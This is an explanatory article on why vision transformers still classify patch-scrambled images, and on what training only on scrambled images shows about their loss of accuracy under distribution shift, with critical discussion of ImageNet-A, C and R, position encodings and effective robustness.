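# Non-robust features in vision transformers: accurate on familiar images, unreliable under distribution shift

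## How a vision transformer classifies an image and how its robustness is measured

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images by cutting them into square patches and processing the patches much as a language model processes words. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that ViTs still correctly classify many images whose patches have been shuffled, rotated or replaced until people can hardly tell what the images show. A ViT trained only on such images stayed accurate on ordinary test photographs but lost close to half its accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other artistic images. They concluded that ViTs rely heavily on features that predict the right label but do not help a person recognise the class, and that these features fail when the images change.

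### From patches to class probabilities

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They adapted the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to accept images with as few changes as they could. Most of the experiments in this report use their ViT-B/16. The "B" stands for the Base size, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and 16 is the side length of a patch in pixels.

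Take a photograph of a magpie, 384 pixels wide and 384 high. The model cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a matrix, the same one for every patch, and gets a new vector: the patch's token. This step is the linear projection, and training sets the entries of the matrix. (In the Base model the token also happens to have 768 entries. In the Large model it has 1,024.)

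So far, each token holds the contents of its patch but not the patch's location. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, places close together have similar vectors, as do places in the same row or column. Without position embeddings, the rest of the computation would give the same answer for any order of the patches, because self-attention treats its input as a set. A ViT therefore needs them to make any use of how the magpie's head, wings and tail fit together across patches.

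One more token joins the 576. This is the class token, a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and has no patch of its own. The input to the first layer is then

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{576}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers in patch $i$, $E$ is the projection matrix and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the 577 position embeddings (the class token gets one too).

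The tokens now pass through the 12 layers, and in each layer self-attention moves information between them. From every token the model computes three shorter vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of all 577, which gives 577 scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights:

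$$\text{SA}(z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the Base model. Each layer runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, with separate learned matrices so that they can pick up different relations between tokens. A small two-layer network then processes each token on its own. The attention step and this network each add their output to the token's existing vector.

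After the last transformer layer, a linear layer takes only the class token and turns its 768 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per class. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability, such as "magpie".

Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older standard design for images, combine only nearby values in each layer and apply the same filter everywhere in the picture. In a ViT, any token can draw on any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance in the image between tokens that exchanged information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers spanned most of the picture while others stayed local. Several early studies found ViTs more robust than CNNs and suggested this long reach as the reason, since it could let a ViT capture the overall structure of an object. But the architecture permits comparisons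 between distant patches without requiring them. If a few dozen patches of black-and-white feather are enough to identify a magpie, nothing in the equations above makes the class token depend on the bird's shape as well.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

ViTs need a lot of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on a mid-sized dataset without strong regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting its training images too closely), the ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. The usual remedy is to train in two stages.

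In pre-training, the model learns to classify a large collection of images, typically at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In fine-tuning, the researchers replace the final classification layers with a new layer that has one output per class of the target dataset, then train the whole model further on that dataset. They usually raise the resolution to 384 by 384. The patches stay 16 by 16 pixels, so the grid grows to 24 by 24, and the researchers interpolate the old position embeddings to fill it.

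Two collections matter here. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k contains ImageNet-1k and is roughly ten times as large, with about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. A model can go through pre-training on either one and then fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, so that it ends up choosing among the same 1,000 classes in both cases. (Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k after pre-training on ImageNet-1k sounds redundant, but the higher resolution improves the result.)

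The choice of pre-training set makes a large difference, so a ViT's robustness score means little unless the pre-training set is reported with it. Qin and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training, in both cases using Rand-Augment, a common recipe of random alterations to the training images. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the model that had seen only ImageNet-1k reached 79.1% accuracy, and the one with ImageNet-21k pre-training reached 84.4%. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, which the next part describes, they reached 7.2% and 28.7%.

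### Three test sets for distribution shift

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images from the same source as the training images. For these models, the test images are the ImageNet-1k validation set, which was collected in the same effort as the training images but is not used in training. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

A distribution shift is a change in the source or style of the images between training and use. Images can change in too many ways for a single test set to measure robustness to all of them. Qin and colleagues used three test sets, which were built in quite different ways.

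ImageNet-C tests how well a model classifies damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), using software to add simulated noise, blur, bad weather and digital artefacts to the ImageNet validation images. The benchmark has 15 types of corruption, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Four further types are meant for tuning models before testing. Qin and colleagues count all 19, which makes 95 altered versions of the validation set. Most of these versions degrade the fine detail but preserve the object's position and outline. The Rand-Augment model with ImageNet-1k pre-training scored 55.2% overall, with 70.4% at the mildest level and 36.1% at the most severe.

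ImageNet-R (for "renditions") tests how well a model handles a change of style. The people who labelled the original ImageNet had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead gathered 30,000 renditions, such as cartoons, embroideries, sculptures, tattoos and toys, covering 200 of the 1,000 classes. Crowd workers filtered the images and graduate students checked them by hand. An embroidered strawberry has roughly the outline of a real one but not its surface texture, so of the three sets, ImageNet-R most directly tests whether a model depends on surface pattern.

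ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, misclassifies. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and label their pictures. They removed an image if the network classified any one of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a limit on repeats of the same mistake reduced these to 1,452, and they picked 80 by hand. They estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%.

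Many of the mistakes in ImageNet-A involve the object's surroundings. For instance, the networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Other mistakes involve colour, texture or an odd pose, so the cause cannot be inferred from a low score alone. The way the images were selected also complicates comparisons between architectures. It guarantees that a ResNet-50 scores badly, and networks that make similar mistakes will tend to score badly too, so a ViT's lead over a ResNet-50 partly reflects the selection.

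### Which scores can be compared

For ImageNet-C, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet-1k is a good measure of the shift's effect, because the two sets have the same photographs and 1,000 classes and differ only in the corruption.

The error rate on all of ImageNet-1k is a less suitable baseline for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, because each covers only 200 classes, chosen so that most mistakes would be serious ones, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle rather than confusing two breeds of terrier. Hendrycks and Dietterich give an error rate of 23.9% for a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet-1k, while Hendrycks and colleagues give 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 63.9% on the renditions themselves. The change in style therefore raises the error rate by 56 percentage points on the same classes. Subtracting the 1,000-class figure instead would give 40 points and understate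 the effect.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also use different sets of 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out rare and overlapping classes when they built ImageNet-A, whereas the choice for ImageNet-R also depended on which objects people like to draw (strawberries more than radiators). Qin and colleagues do not say whether they limited their ViTs' predictions on these two sets to 200 classes or allowed all 1,000. Limiting the classes makes the task easier, so their figures may not match those of other papers even for the same model.

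Hendrycks and Dietterich reported results on ImageNet-C as mean corruption error rather than plain accuracy. This score divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early CNN, and averages the results over the 15 main types. Lower is better, and values can exceed 100. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which cannot be compared directly with an accuracy over 19 types, such as the 55.2% above.

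Comparisons between two models are most trustworthy when both have the same test set, pre-training data and choice of classes. Qin and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their central experiment, which uses the same tests to score an ordinary ViT-B/16 and a counterpart trained on scrambled images.

### Features, and two meanings of "non-robust"

In this literature, a feature is any function of the image that the classifier can use as evidence for a class, whether or not it corresponds to something with a name, such as a beak. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on the training distribution.

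A useful feature is non-robust under shift if its correlation with the label weakens or vanishes when the distribution changes. For example, people tend to photograph cows on pasture, so the greenness of the lower half of an image is a useful feature for the class "cow". In a photo of a cow on a beach, this feature no longer points to the right answer, even though nobody has tampered with the image.

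An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the second meaning of the term, a feature is non-robust under perturbation if such a change can destroy or reverse the feature's correlation with the label. Suppose the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That is far too little to turn a meadow into sand, so the lower half of the image stays green. But if photographs of cows also tend to contain a faint pixel pattern, only 2 steps strong, a classifier could use it, and the attacker could erase it or replace it with its opposite.

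The pasture feature therefore fails under distribution shift but holds up under adversarial attack, so evidence of one kind of non-robustness is not necessarily evidence of the other. Whether people can understand a feature is a separate question, since anyone can recognize a green field even though that feature fails under shift.

The term "non-robust features" came out of research on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made it widely known in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which gave it a formal definition that includes an attacker. The phrase may be slightly older, since it also occurs in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Qin and colleagues applied it to patch features in ViTs in a 2021 paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the following year. They do not cite the 2019 definition, and they ran no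 adversarial attacks. Their evidence that the surviving patch features are "useful but non-robust" is the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A, C and R, which is evidence of non-robustness under distribution shift.

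## What vision transformers still recognise after an image's patches are scrambled

Qin and colleagues tested whether ViTs use an object's overall structure. They altered the ImageNet validation images to destroy most of this structure but keep the local detail, then counted how often the models still gave the original label.

### Three ways to scramble an image

The three alterations are called patch-based transformations. Two of them work on square blocks, whose sides are normally a multiple of 16 pixels. A block can therefore contain several of the 16-pixel patches that the model turns into tokens, but no patch is split between two blocks.

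P-Shuffle cuts the image into blocks and puts them back in random order. With 32-pixel blocks, a 384 × 384 pixel image has 12 × 12 = 144 blocks of four patches each. Every pixel of the magpie is still there, but the eye may be in the bottom left corner and pieces of the tail in several places.

P-Rotate keeps every block in place and rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random for each block, so about a quarter of the blocks stay upright. The rough layout of colours survives, but outlines that ran from one block into the next are broken.

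P-Infill replaces the centre of the image with copies of the surrounding patches, which stay in place. If the centre is rows 7 to 18 and columns 7 to 18 of the 24 by 24 grid, P-Infill replaces 12 × 12 = 144 of the 576 patches, a replacement rate of 0.25. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so P-Infill often removes much of the object and keeps the background, whereas P-Shuffle keeps all of the object and the background.

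### Why shuffling patches amounts to shuffling position embeddings

For a ViT, P-Shuffle has an exact equivalent: leave the image alone and hand out the position embeddings in the wrong order. To see why, write the patches as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be the permutation matrix that reorders them. (The class token keeps its place, so it can be left out.) The tokens of the shuffled image are

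$$PXE + E_{\text{pos}} = P\,(XE + P^{\top}E_{\text{pos}})$$

The bracket on the right contains the original image with its position embeddings rearranged. The $P$ in front of it only lists the tokens in a different order, and self-attention passes such a reordering straight through:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Pq)(Pk)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)Pv = P\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v$$

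Attention still gives each token the same weighted average of values. The small network in each layer processes every token separately, so order doesn't affect it either, and the final classifier uses only the class token. Shuffling the patches therefore produces the same prediction as leaving the image intact and rearranging its position embeddings.

A ViT that ignored its position embeddings would therefore be exactly as accurate on shuffled images as on intact ones, so any loss of accuracy comes from the model's use of position. But the loss is an imperfect measure of that use. Shuffling blocks of 32 pixels preserves the arrangement of the four patches inside each block. Shuffling also gives the model false positions, which may reduce accuracy more than missing positions would.

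The argument does not cover P-Rotate, because rotating a patch rearranges the pixels inside it and therefore changes the token. The argument also requires full self-attention. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* that transformers for long sequences often approximate attention in ways that make patch order matter. In such models, accuracy on ImageNet-1k rose by up to 3 percentage points when they replaced the usual row-by-row order with a better one.

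### How much accuracy survives

Qin and colleagues ran P-Shuffle on a normally trained ViT-B/16 and on BiT-ResNet101-3, a CNN with nearly the same accuracy on intact images.

| Model | Intact images | 32-pixel blocks | 24-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1% | 57.8% | 32.9% |
| BiT-ResNet101-3 | 84.0% | 24.6% | 9.2% |

With 32-pixel blocks, the ViT keeps 69% of its original accuracy, compared with 29% for the CNN. Qin and colleagues also tested ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k on all three transformations, and accuracy was always far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. They saw a similar pattern after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. ViT-B/16 assigns a high probability to the original class for some of the scrambled pictures in the paper, including a magpie and a keeshond (a breed of dog).

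The contents of the patches are thus often enough for a correct answer. The ViT still uses their arrangement when it is intact, since shuffling lowers its accuracy by 26 percentage points with the larger blocks and 51 with the smaller ones. A classifier that used only colour would probably also beat the 0.1% expected by chance, so the comparison with the CNN is more informative than the comparison with chance.

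### Whether the patch grid is part of the cause

Qin and colleagues conjecture that ViTs tolerate shuffling partly because their patches do not overlap. If the shuffled blocks line up with the patches, the seams between blocks fall between tokens. Each token then looks like one from an ordinary photograph, and only its position is wrong. A CNN's filters slide across the seams and pick up edges that were not in the original image.

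This is why they included the 24-pixel blocks, which do not line up with 16-pixel patches. In a 384-pixel image, a seam between blocks runs through every third row and every third column of patches. Of the 576 patches, 256 contain pixels from one block, 256 from two, and 64 from four. Accuracy falls from 57.8% to 32.9%, as the conjecture predicts.

But the 24-pixel blocks are also smaller. There are 256 of them instead of 144, so each shows less of the object and shuffling destroys more of the arrangement. The CNN has no 16-pixel patch grid for the blocks to be misaligned with, yet its accuracy also drops, from 24.6% to 9.2%, a larger relative loss than the ViT's (63% against 43%). Comparing only these two block sizes therefore cannot separate the effect of misalignment from that of block size.

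Blocks of 16 pixels would help to separate the effects of size and alignment, since they are smaller still but line up perfectly with the model's patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on DeiT models, a family of ViTs trained with heavy data augmentation. They cut 224-pixel images into grids of various sizes and shuffled the pieces. Accuracy peaked at 196 pieces, where each piece matches one patch. Size alone wouldn't explain a peak there, so alignment does seem to matter, although neither experiment trained a ViT with overlapping patches, which would be the direct test. Alignment also can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 is more than three times as accurate as the CNN even with misaligned blocks.

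### The same result read as a strength

In a paper published the same year as Qin and colleagues' paper, Naseer and colleagues found much the same insensitivity to patch scrambling, but they listed it among the advantages of ViTs.

"Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers" mainly studies occlusion, where something hides part of the object. Its PatchDrop procedure sets the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero. With half the patches removed, the small DeiT model still reached 70% accuracy on ImageNet, while a ResNet-50 of similar size fell to 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the image removed. The ViTs also held up better than the CNNs when patches were dropped selectively, using another ViT's attention to tell the object from the background.

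One possible explanation was that position embeddings let the model use the locations of the remaining patches to infer what was missing. Naseer and colleagues tested this by shuffling the patches. DeiT models kept their accuracy better than CNNs, and a ViT without any position encoding still performed reasonably well and tolerated shuffling even better. The researchers concluded that position encodings are not crucial for correct classification, and credited the robustness to attention, which can shift to whatever useful content is left. DeiT models trained with smaller patches were less accurate overall and more sensitive to shuffling.

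The two groups agree on most of the facts but differ on how a model should classify a scrambled image. The right answer is hardly in dispute for occlusion, because a magpie behind a fence is still a magpie with its visible parts in their proper places, and a good classifier should label it as one. Shuffling is less clear-cut. If the model still labels the shuffled image a magpie, that is a sign of robustness when a person could also identify the bird, but of excessive invariance when a person could no longer make out anything, since the label should then have changed. High accuracy on shuffled images is compatible with both readings, so its interpretation depends largely on what people can recognise in them.

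### What people can recognise

Qin and colleagues did not test human participants. They print examples, some of which they say were not hand-picked, and write that the class is hard to recognise in most cases. When they later compare models with people, they assume that human accuracy is close to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured human performance on shuffled images. Twenty participants sorted pictures into 16 broad categories such as airplane, knife and oven. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut off further visual processing. On pictures shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid, participants kept 76% of their accuracy on intact pictures. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28%, the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and the newer CNN ConvNeXtV2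 kept 65%.

People did clearly better than chance on that task, and they tolerated the shuffling better than any of these three networks. The result does not transfer directly to the comparison of ViT-B/16 with the CNN, because Qin and colleagues used 144 or 256 blocks rather than 36, and 1,000 classes rather than 16. Burgert and colleagues also chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the pictures were probably easy, but participants had only a fifth of a second to look.

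Human accuracy on a 12 by 12 grid is likely to be well below 76% of normal, but a figure of 0.1% is hard to believe. Someone who sees scattered black and white feathers next to bits of lawn can guess that the image shows a bird, and a birdwatcher might get the species. It is therefore plausible that humans get little information about the class from the surviving features, but the stronger claim that these features are "not indicative" of the class to humans is unproven. Testing it properly would require asking people who know the same 1,000 classes to sort the same images into them.

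The human data also make shuffling a less clear test for bad features. When the blocks are coarse, a model that loses most of its accuracy behaves less like a person than one that keeps it. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on images paired with text behaved most like people across their tests, which also included removing texture and colour.

### What position encodings contribute

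ViTs can do so much without the correct patch order that it is unclear what they gain from position information. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) trained small ViTs from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes with different ways of encoding position. These were the learned embeddings described earlier, fixed sinusoidal encodings built from waves of different lengths, and rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the patch's location. Another model had no position encoding, and one had learned embeddings but received its patches in a new random order at every training step.

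After training, he measured accuracy on intact images and the share of it that each model lost under severe JPEG compression and under blur.

| Position information | Accuracy on intact images | Share lost under JPEG | Share lost under blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 64.1% | 43% | 18% |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7% | 44% | 21% |
| Rotary | 69.0% | 30% | 15% |
| None | 56.8% | 65% | 30% |
| Learned, random patch order | 56.0% | 63% | 24% |

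The model without position information is 7 points less accurate on intact images than the one with learned embeddings. The gap is much wider under JPEG compression, where accuracy, calculated from the table, is about 36% with learned embeddings and 20% without position information. The model trained on random patch orders does about as badly as the one without position information, which makes sense because its embeddings don't reliably indicate location.

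Mannes also scaled down the learned embeddings of a trained model. Reducing them to 40% of their normal size raised the share of accuracy lost under JPEG compression from 43% to 63%. He acknowledges that this increase may partly reflect giving the model an input it was never trained on.

These results suggest that a ViT can recognise familiar images without much of the patch arrangement, but needs it more when local detail is damaged. The experiments used models with 22 million parameters, 100 classes and two kinds of corruption, JPEG compression and blur. Both corruptions directly damage the contents of the patches, so one would expect the arrangement to help most under these shifts. Mannes makes no claim about other shifts, such as changes in scene content.

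### Whether newer models use the arrangement

Several widely used image encoders are ViTs trained without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tested how well a linear model could predict a patch's location from the encoder's final output for that patch. They used microscope images with no natural top or bottom, so a patch's content gave little clue to its location. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, DINOv3 scored 0.97 and the Base version of DINOv2 0.76, against 0.12 for CLIP and 0.07 for a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The self-supervised models therefore still encode position in their final output, but this does not establish that they need it to recognise objects.

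The same researchers removed the position embeddings from a small DINOv2 model and fine-tuned it to reproduce its original features. Its score on ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling the regions of a scene, barely changed. But when they enlarged an image so that a single object covered many more patches, the altered model's features varied with local colour and texture, while the original model's features stayed consistent across the object.

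Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether a model can use arrangement in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to create sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts. A model that only collected evidence from the individual pieces would tend to give both pictures the same label and so get at least one wrong.

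A ViT-B/16 trained on class labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, DINOv2 got 61.1%, and a SigLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 layout got 77.8%. The SigLIP model and the label-trained ViT have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), so this difference doesn't show up on ordinary test images. The best models came close to human scores.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention inside the models. When they limited each DINOv2 patch to exchanging information with patches at most two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches had little effect. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches. Both models have the same kind of attention, so the difference has to come largely from how they were trained. Training on text or on images alone seems to encourage the use of long-range structure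 more than training on class labels does.

A model with a good anagram score might still recognise shuffled photographs. It could use the arrangement when there is one and rely on the individual patches when there isn't, much as people seem to do with a 6 by 6 grid. Similarly, if a later part of a system is insensitive to shuffling, that doesn't show that the encoder is too. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes an experiment with LLaVA 1.5, which passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. Shuffling the image tokens before they reached the language model only slightly reduced performance on questions about images. But the encoder had already processed the patches in their original positions, so the tokens could carry information about the arrangement regardless of their order.

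## Training a vision transformer only on scrambled images

A normally trained ViT gives many scrambled images their original label, using features that survive scrambling. Those features might work just as well on drawings and damaged photographs. To find out, Qin and colleagues trained new ViTs only on scrambled images, which left them little else to learn from, and tested them under distribution shift.

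### The design

The researchers applied a patch-based transformation to every training image and kept the original label. A ViT in the P-Shuffle group therefore had to learn the label "magpie", for example, from images in which the bird's eye, wings and tail were scattered across the picture. Other groups trained on P-Rotate or P-Infill images, and each group contained several models with different block sizes or replacement rates.

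The baseline was an ordinary ViT-B/16. The scrambled-image models used the same training settings, taken from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, so that the models differed only in their training images. The baseline's accuracy matches that of the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The scrambled-image models were presumably also pre-trained and then fine-tuned, with scrambled images in both stages.

All models then classified intact images from the ImageNet-1k validation set, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Even ordinary photographs differ slightly from the training data of a model trained only on scrambled images. This probably matters little for P-Shuffle. If each image gets a new random order every time, the model learns not to depend on where a block is, and the intact order is one of the possible orders. P-Rotate leaves about a quarter of the blocks upright, so the training data includes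 upright patches too. P-Infill creates a larger mismatch, because the centre of every training image held only copies of the surrounding patches, and the model first processes the real centre of a photograph at test time.

### The results

The ViT trained on shuffled images reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, 5 percentage points below the baseline. Its accuracy fell much further below the baseline on images with a distribution shift.

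| Test images | Change from the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k validation set | −5 |
| ImageNet-A | −12.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −17 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest Gaussian noise | −22.7 |

Qin and colleagues report a loss of close to 50% of the baseline's accuracy under distribution shift. They describe the same pattern for P-Rotate and P-Infill, where accuracy drops slightly on ordinary images and significantly on the robustness benchmarks.

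The paper gives the largest difference within each group of models, so the numbers for P-Shuffle may come from different block sizes. The contrast still holds because no P-Shuffle model lost more than 5 points on ImageNet-1k, including the one that lost 17 on ImageNet-R.

If 17 points is close to half of the baseline's score on ImageNet-R, the baseline must have scored 34% or somewhat higher. A similar ViT-B/16 that Qin and colleagues trained with Rand-Augment and ImageNet-21k scored 38.7%. The P-Shuffle model therefore probably scored between 17% and 22%.

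### The argument in steps

Together with the tests on normally trained ViTs, this experiment supports an argument that one can write out as follows:

1. A normally trained ViT gives many scrambled images their original label.
2. It therefore relies heavily on features that survive scrambling.
3. People can hardly recognise the scrambled images, so these features do not indicate the class to a person.
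4. A ViT trained only on scrambled images has to use the surviving features, and it stays accurate on ordinary photographs. The surviving features are therefore useful.
5. The same ViT loses about half of the baseline's accuracy under distribution shift. The surviving features are therefore non-robust under shift.

Conclusion: normally trained ViTs rely heavily on features that are useful but non-robust under shift, and this reliance limits their accuracy on shifted images.

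The claim about people is weaker than it looks, since humans recognise coarsely shuffled pictures quite well. The strongest part of the argument is the claim that the features that survive scrambling are useful. The model was trained only on scrambled images, so it could not have reached 79.1% accuracy on 1,000 classes unless those features were good evidence for the label.

Scrambling leaves more than surface pattern, though. A block of 32 by 32 pixels can show a whole eye or the tip of a beak. Self-attention can also compare any two patches, so a ViT might in principle match the edges of the blocks like jigsaw pieces and work out part of the original arrangement. "Surviving features" therefore means anything a model can compute from the blocks without being given their original positions, and texture is only one of several possibilities.

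### Missing information or harmful features

The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R might occur because the features the model learned from scrambled images lead to wrong predictions when the style changes. Alternatively, those features might become less informative, while the features that would have helped are missing.

The thread in the embroidered strawberry might count as strong evidence for "wool", which is also an ImageNet class. In that case the surviving features are harmful, and an ordinary ViT would do better if it relied less on them. But if the thread isn't evidence for any particular class, the surviving features do no harm, because an ordinary ViT can still use the outline to get the right answer. A ViT trained on shuffled images probably gets the strawberry wrong in both cases, because it never learned to use the outline.

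Comparing the P-Shuffle model with the baseline can't separate these cases. Training on shuffled images removes the arrangement of the blocks, so the comparison measures how much the arrangement contributes, which is about 5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 17 on renditions. In-distribution accuracy therefore badly understates the value of the arrangement, but this isn't evidence that the features that survive shuffling do damage. The P-Shuffle model presumably also relies on those features for most of the renditions it classifies correctly.

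Mannes's results with small ViTs come close to a partial replication. On intact images, the model trained on random patch orders was 8 points less accurate than the one trained on the normal order. The gap was about 10 points under blur and about 16 under severe JPEG compression, so the benefit of training on the normal order seems to depend a lot on the type of shift.

A more direct test of harm would be to make an ordinary ViT use the surviving features less and check whether its accuracy under shift rises. Qin and colleagues tried to do this with negative augmentation, and the gains were much smaller than 17 points.

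### Whether an ordinary model relies on these features

The experiment shows that a ViT can reach high accuracy with the features that survive scrambling when no others are available. An ordinary ViT, trained on intact images, could have learned other features or given these much less weight. Similarly, if a ViT trained on line drawings of the ImageNet photographs did well on the originals, that would not show that ordinary ViTs rely on outlines.

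The evidence for actual reliance therefore has to come from the earlier test, in which an ordinary ViT-B/16 kept 57.8% accuracy on shuffled images. That model had never trained on shuffled images, so it must have learned some features that survive shuffling. But because the test removed the correct arrangement, it doesn't show how much weight the model gives these features when that arrangement is available.

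The 17-point gap on ImageNet-R is evidence against the most extreme version of the claim, that the baseline relies only on the features that survive shuffling. If it did, it would do about as badly on renditions as the P-Shuffle model. It classifies roughly twice as many correctly, so it must be using something the P-Shuffle model lacks.

A further test would be to compare the two models' mistakes image by image. For example, both the baseline and the P-Shuffle model might label the embroidered strawberry "wool". If they gave the same wrong label far more often than two unrelated models of similar accuracy do, that would suggest the surviving features cause many of the baseline's errors. If their mistakes had little in common, the baseline's errors on renditions would need another explanation.

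### How bad a loss of half is

ViTs trained on the surviving features score about 20% on ImageNet-R, which is poor but still many times better than random guessing. Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that these models "break down under distribution shifts", but that wording suggests that the models stop working. A ResNet-50 did fail that badly in a different experiment, where its accuracy fell to 0.1% when Naseer and colleagues blanked out half of the patches.

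The "half" is also a comparison between two models on the same shifted images, not the drop in one model's accuracy when the images change. The ordinary ViT falls from 84.1% on ImageNet-1k to between 34% and 39% on ImageNet-R, keeping less than half of its accuracy, while the P-Shuffle model keeps roughly a quarter. These percentages understate the effect of the change in style for both models, because ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R are easier to classify than the full ImageNet-1k validation set. It is fair to say that the P-Shuffle model's loss is much larger than the baseline's, but not that its accuracy collapses.

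### Effective robustness

A more basic problem with comparing the losses is that the P-Shuffle model is a worse classifier than the baseline even on ordinary photographs. Worse classifiers usually do worse on shifted images too, so some of the 17 points may have nothing to do with the kind of features the model uses.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two effects. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its accuracy on the standard test set. The 78 models with ordinary training lay close to a rising curve, so standard accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy under shift. The researchers then asked how far a given model lies above or below the curve. They call this distance effective robustness:

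$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set, and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary models with 79% accuracy on the standard set typically get 25% on the shifted set, a new model that gets 79% and 20% has an effective robustness of −5 points.

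To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues put both accuracies on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ by $\ln(p/(1-p))$. On this scale the curve becomes a straight line:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

Relative robustness is the difference in accuracy under distribution shift between a model trained with some change and the same model trained without it. The losses that Qin and colleagues report are differences of this kind. On ImageNet-R, the P-Shuffle model has a relative robustness of −17 points. Effective robustness would be the better measure for the argument, but Qin and colleagues don't calculate it.

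### How reliable the line is

The correction only makes sense if in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models on several datasets. They used a probit scale, which applies the inverse normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, to each accuracy and is very similar to the logit scale. For ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%.

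In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Miller and colleagues changed the size of the models, stopped training early, or used as little as 1% of the training data. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line. So when an ordinary model is worse for any of these reasons, its loss of accuracy under shift is predictable.

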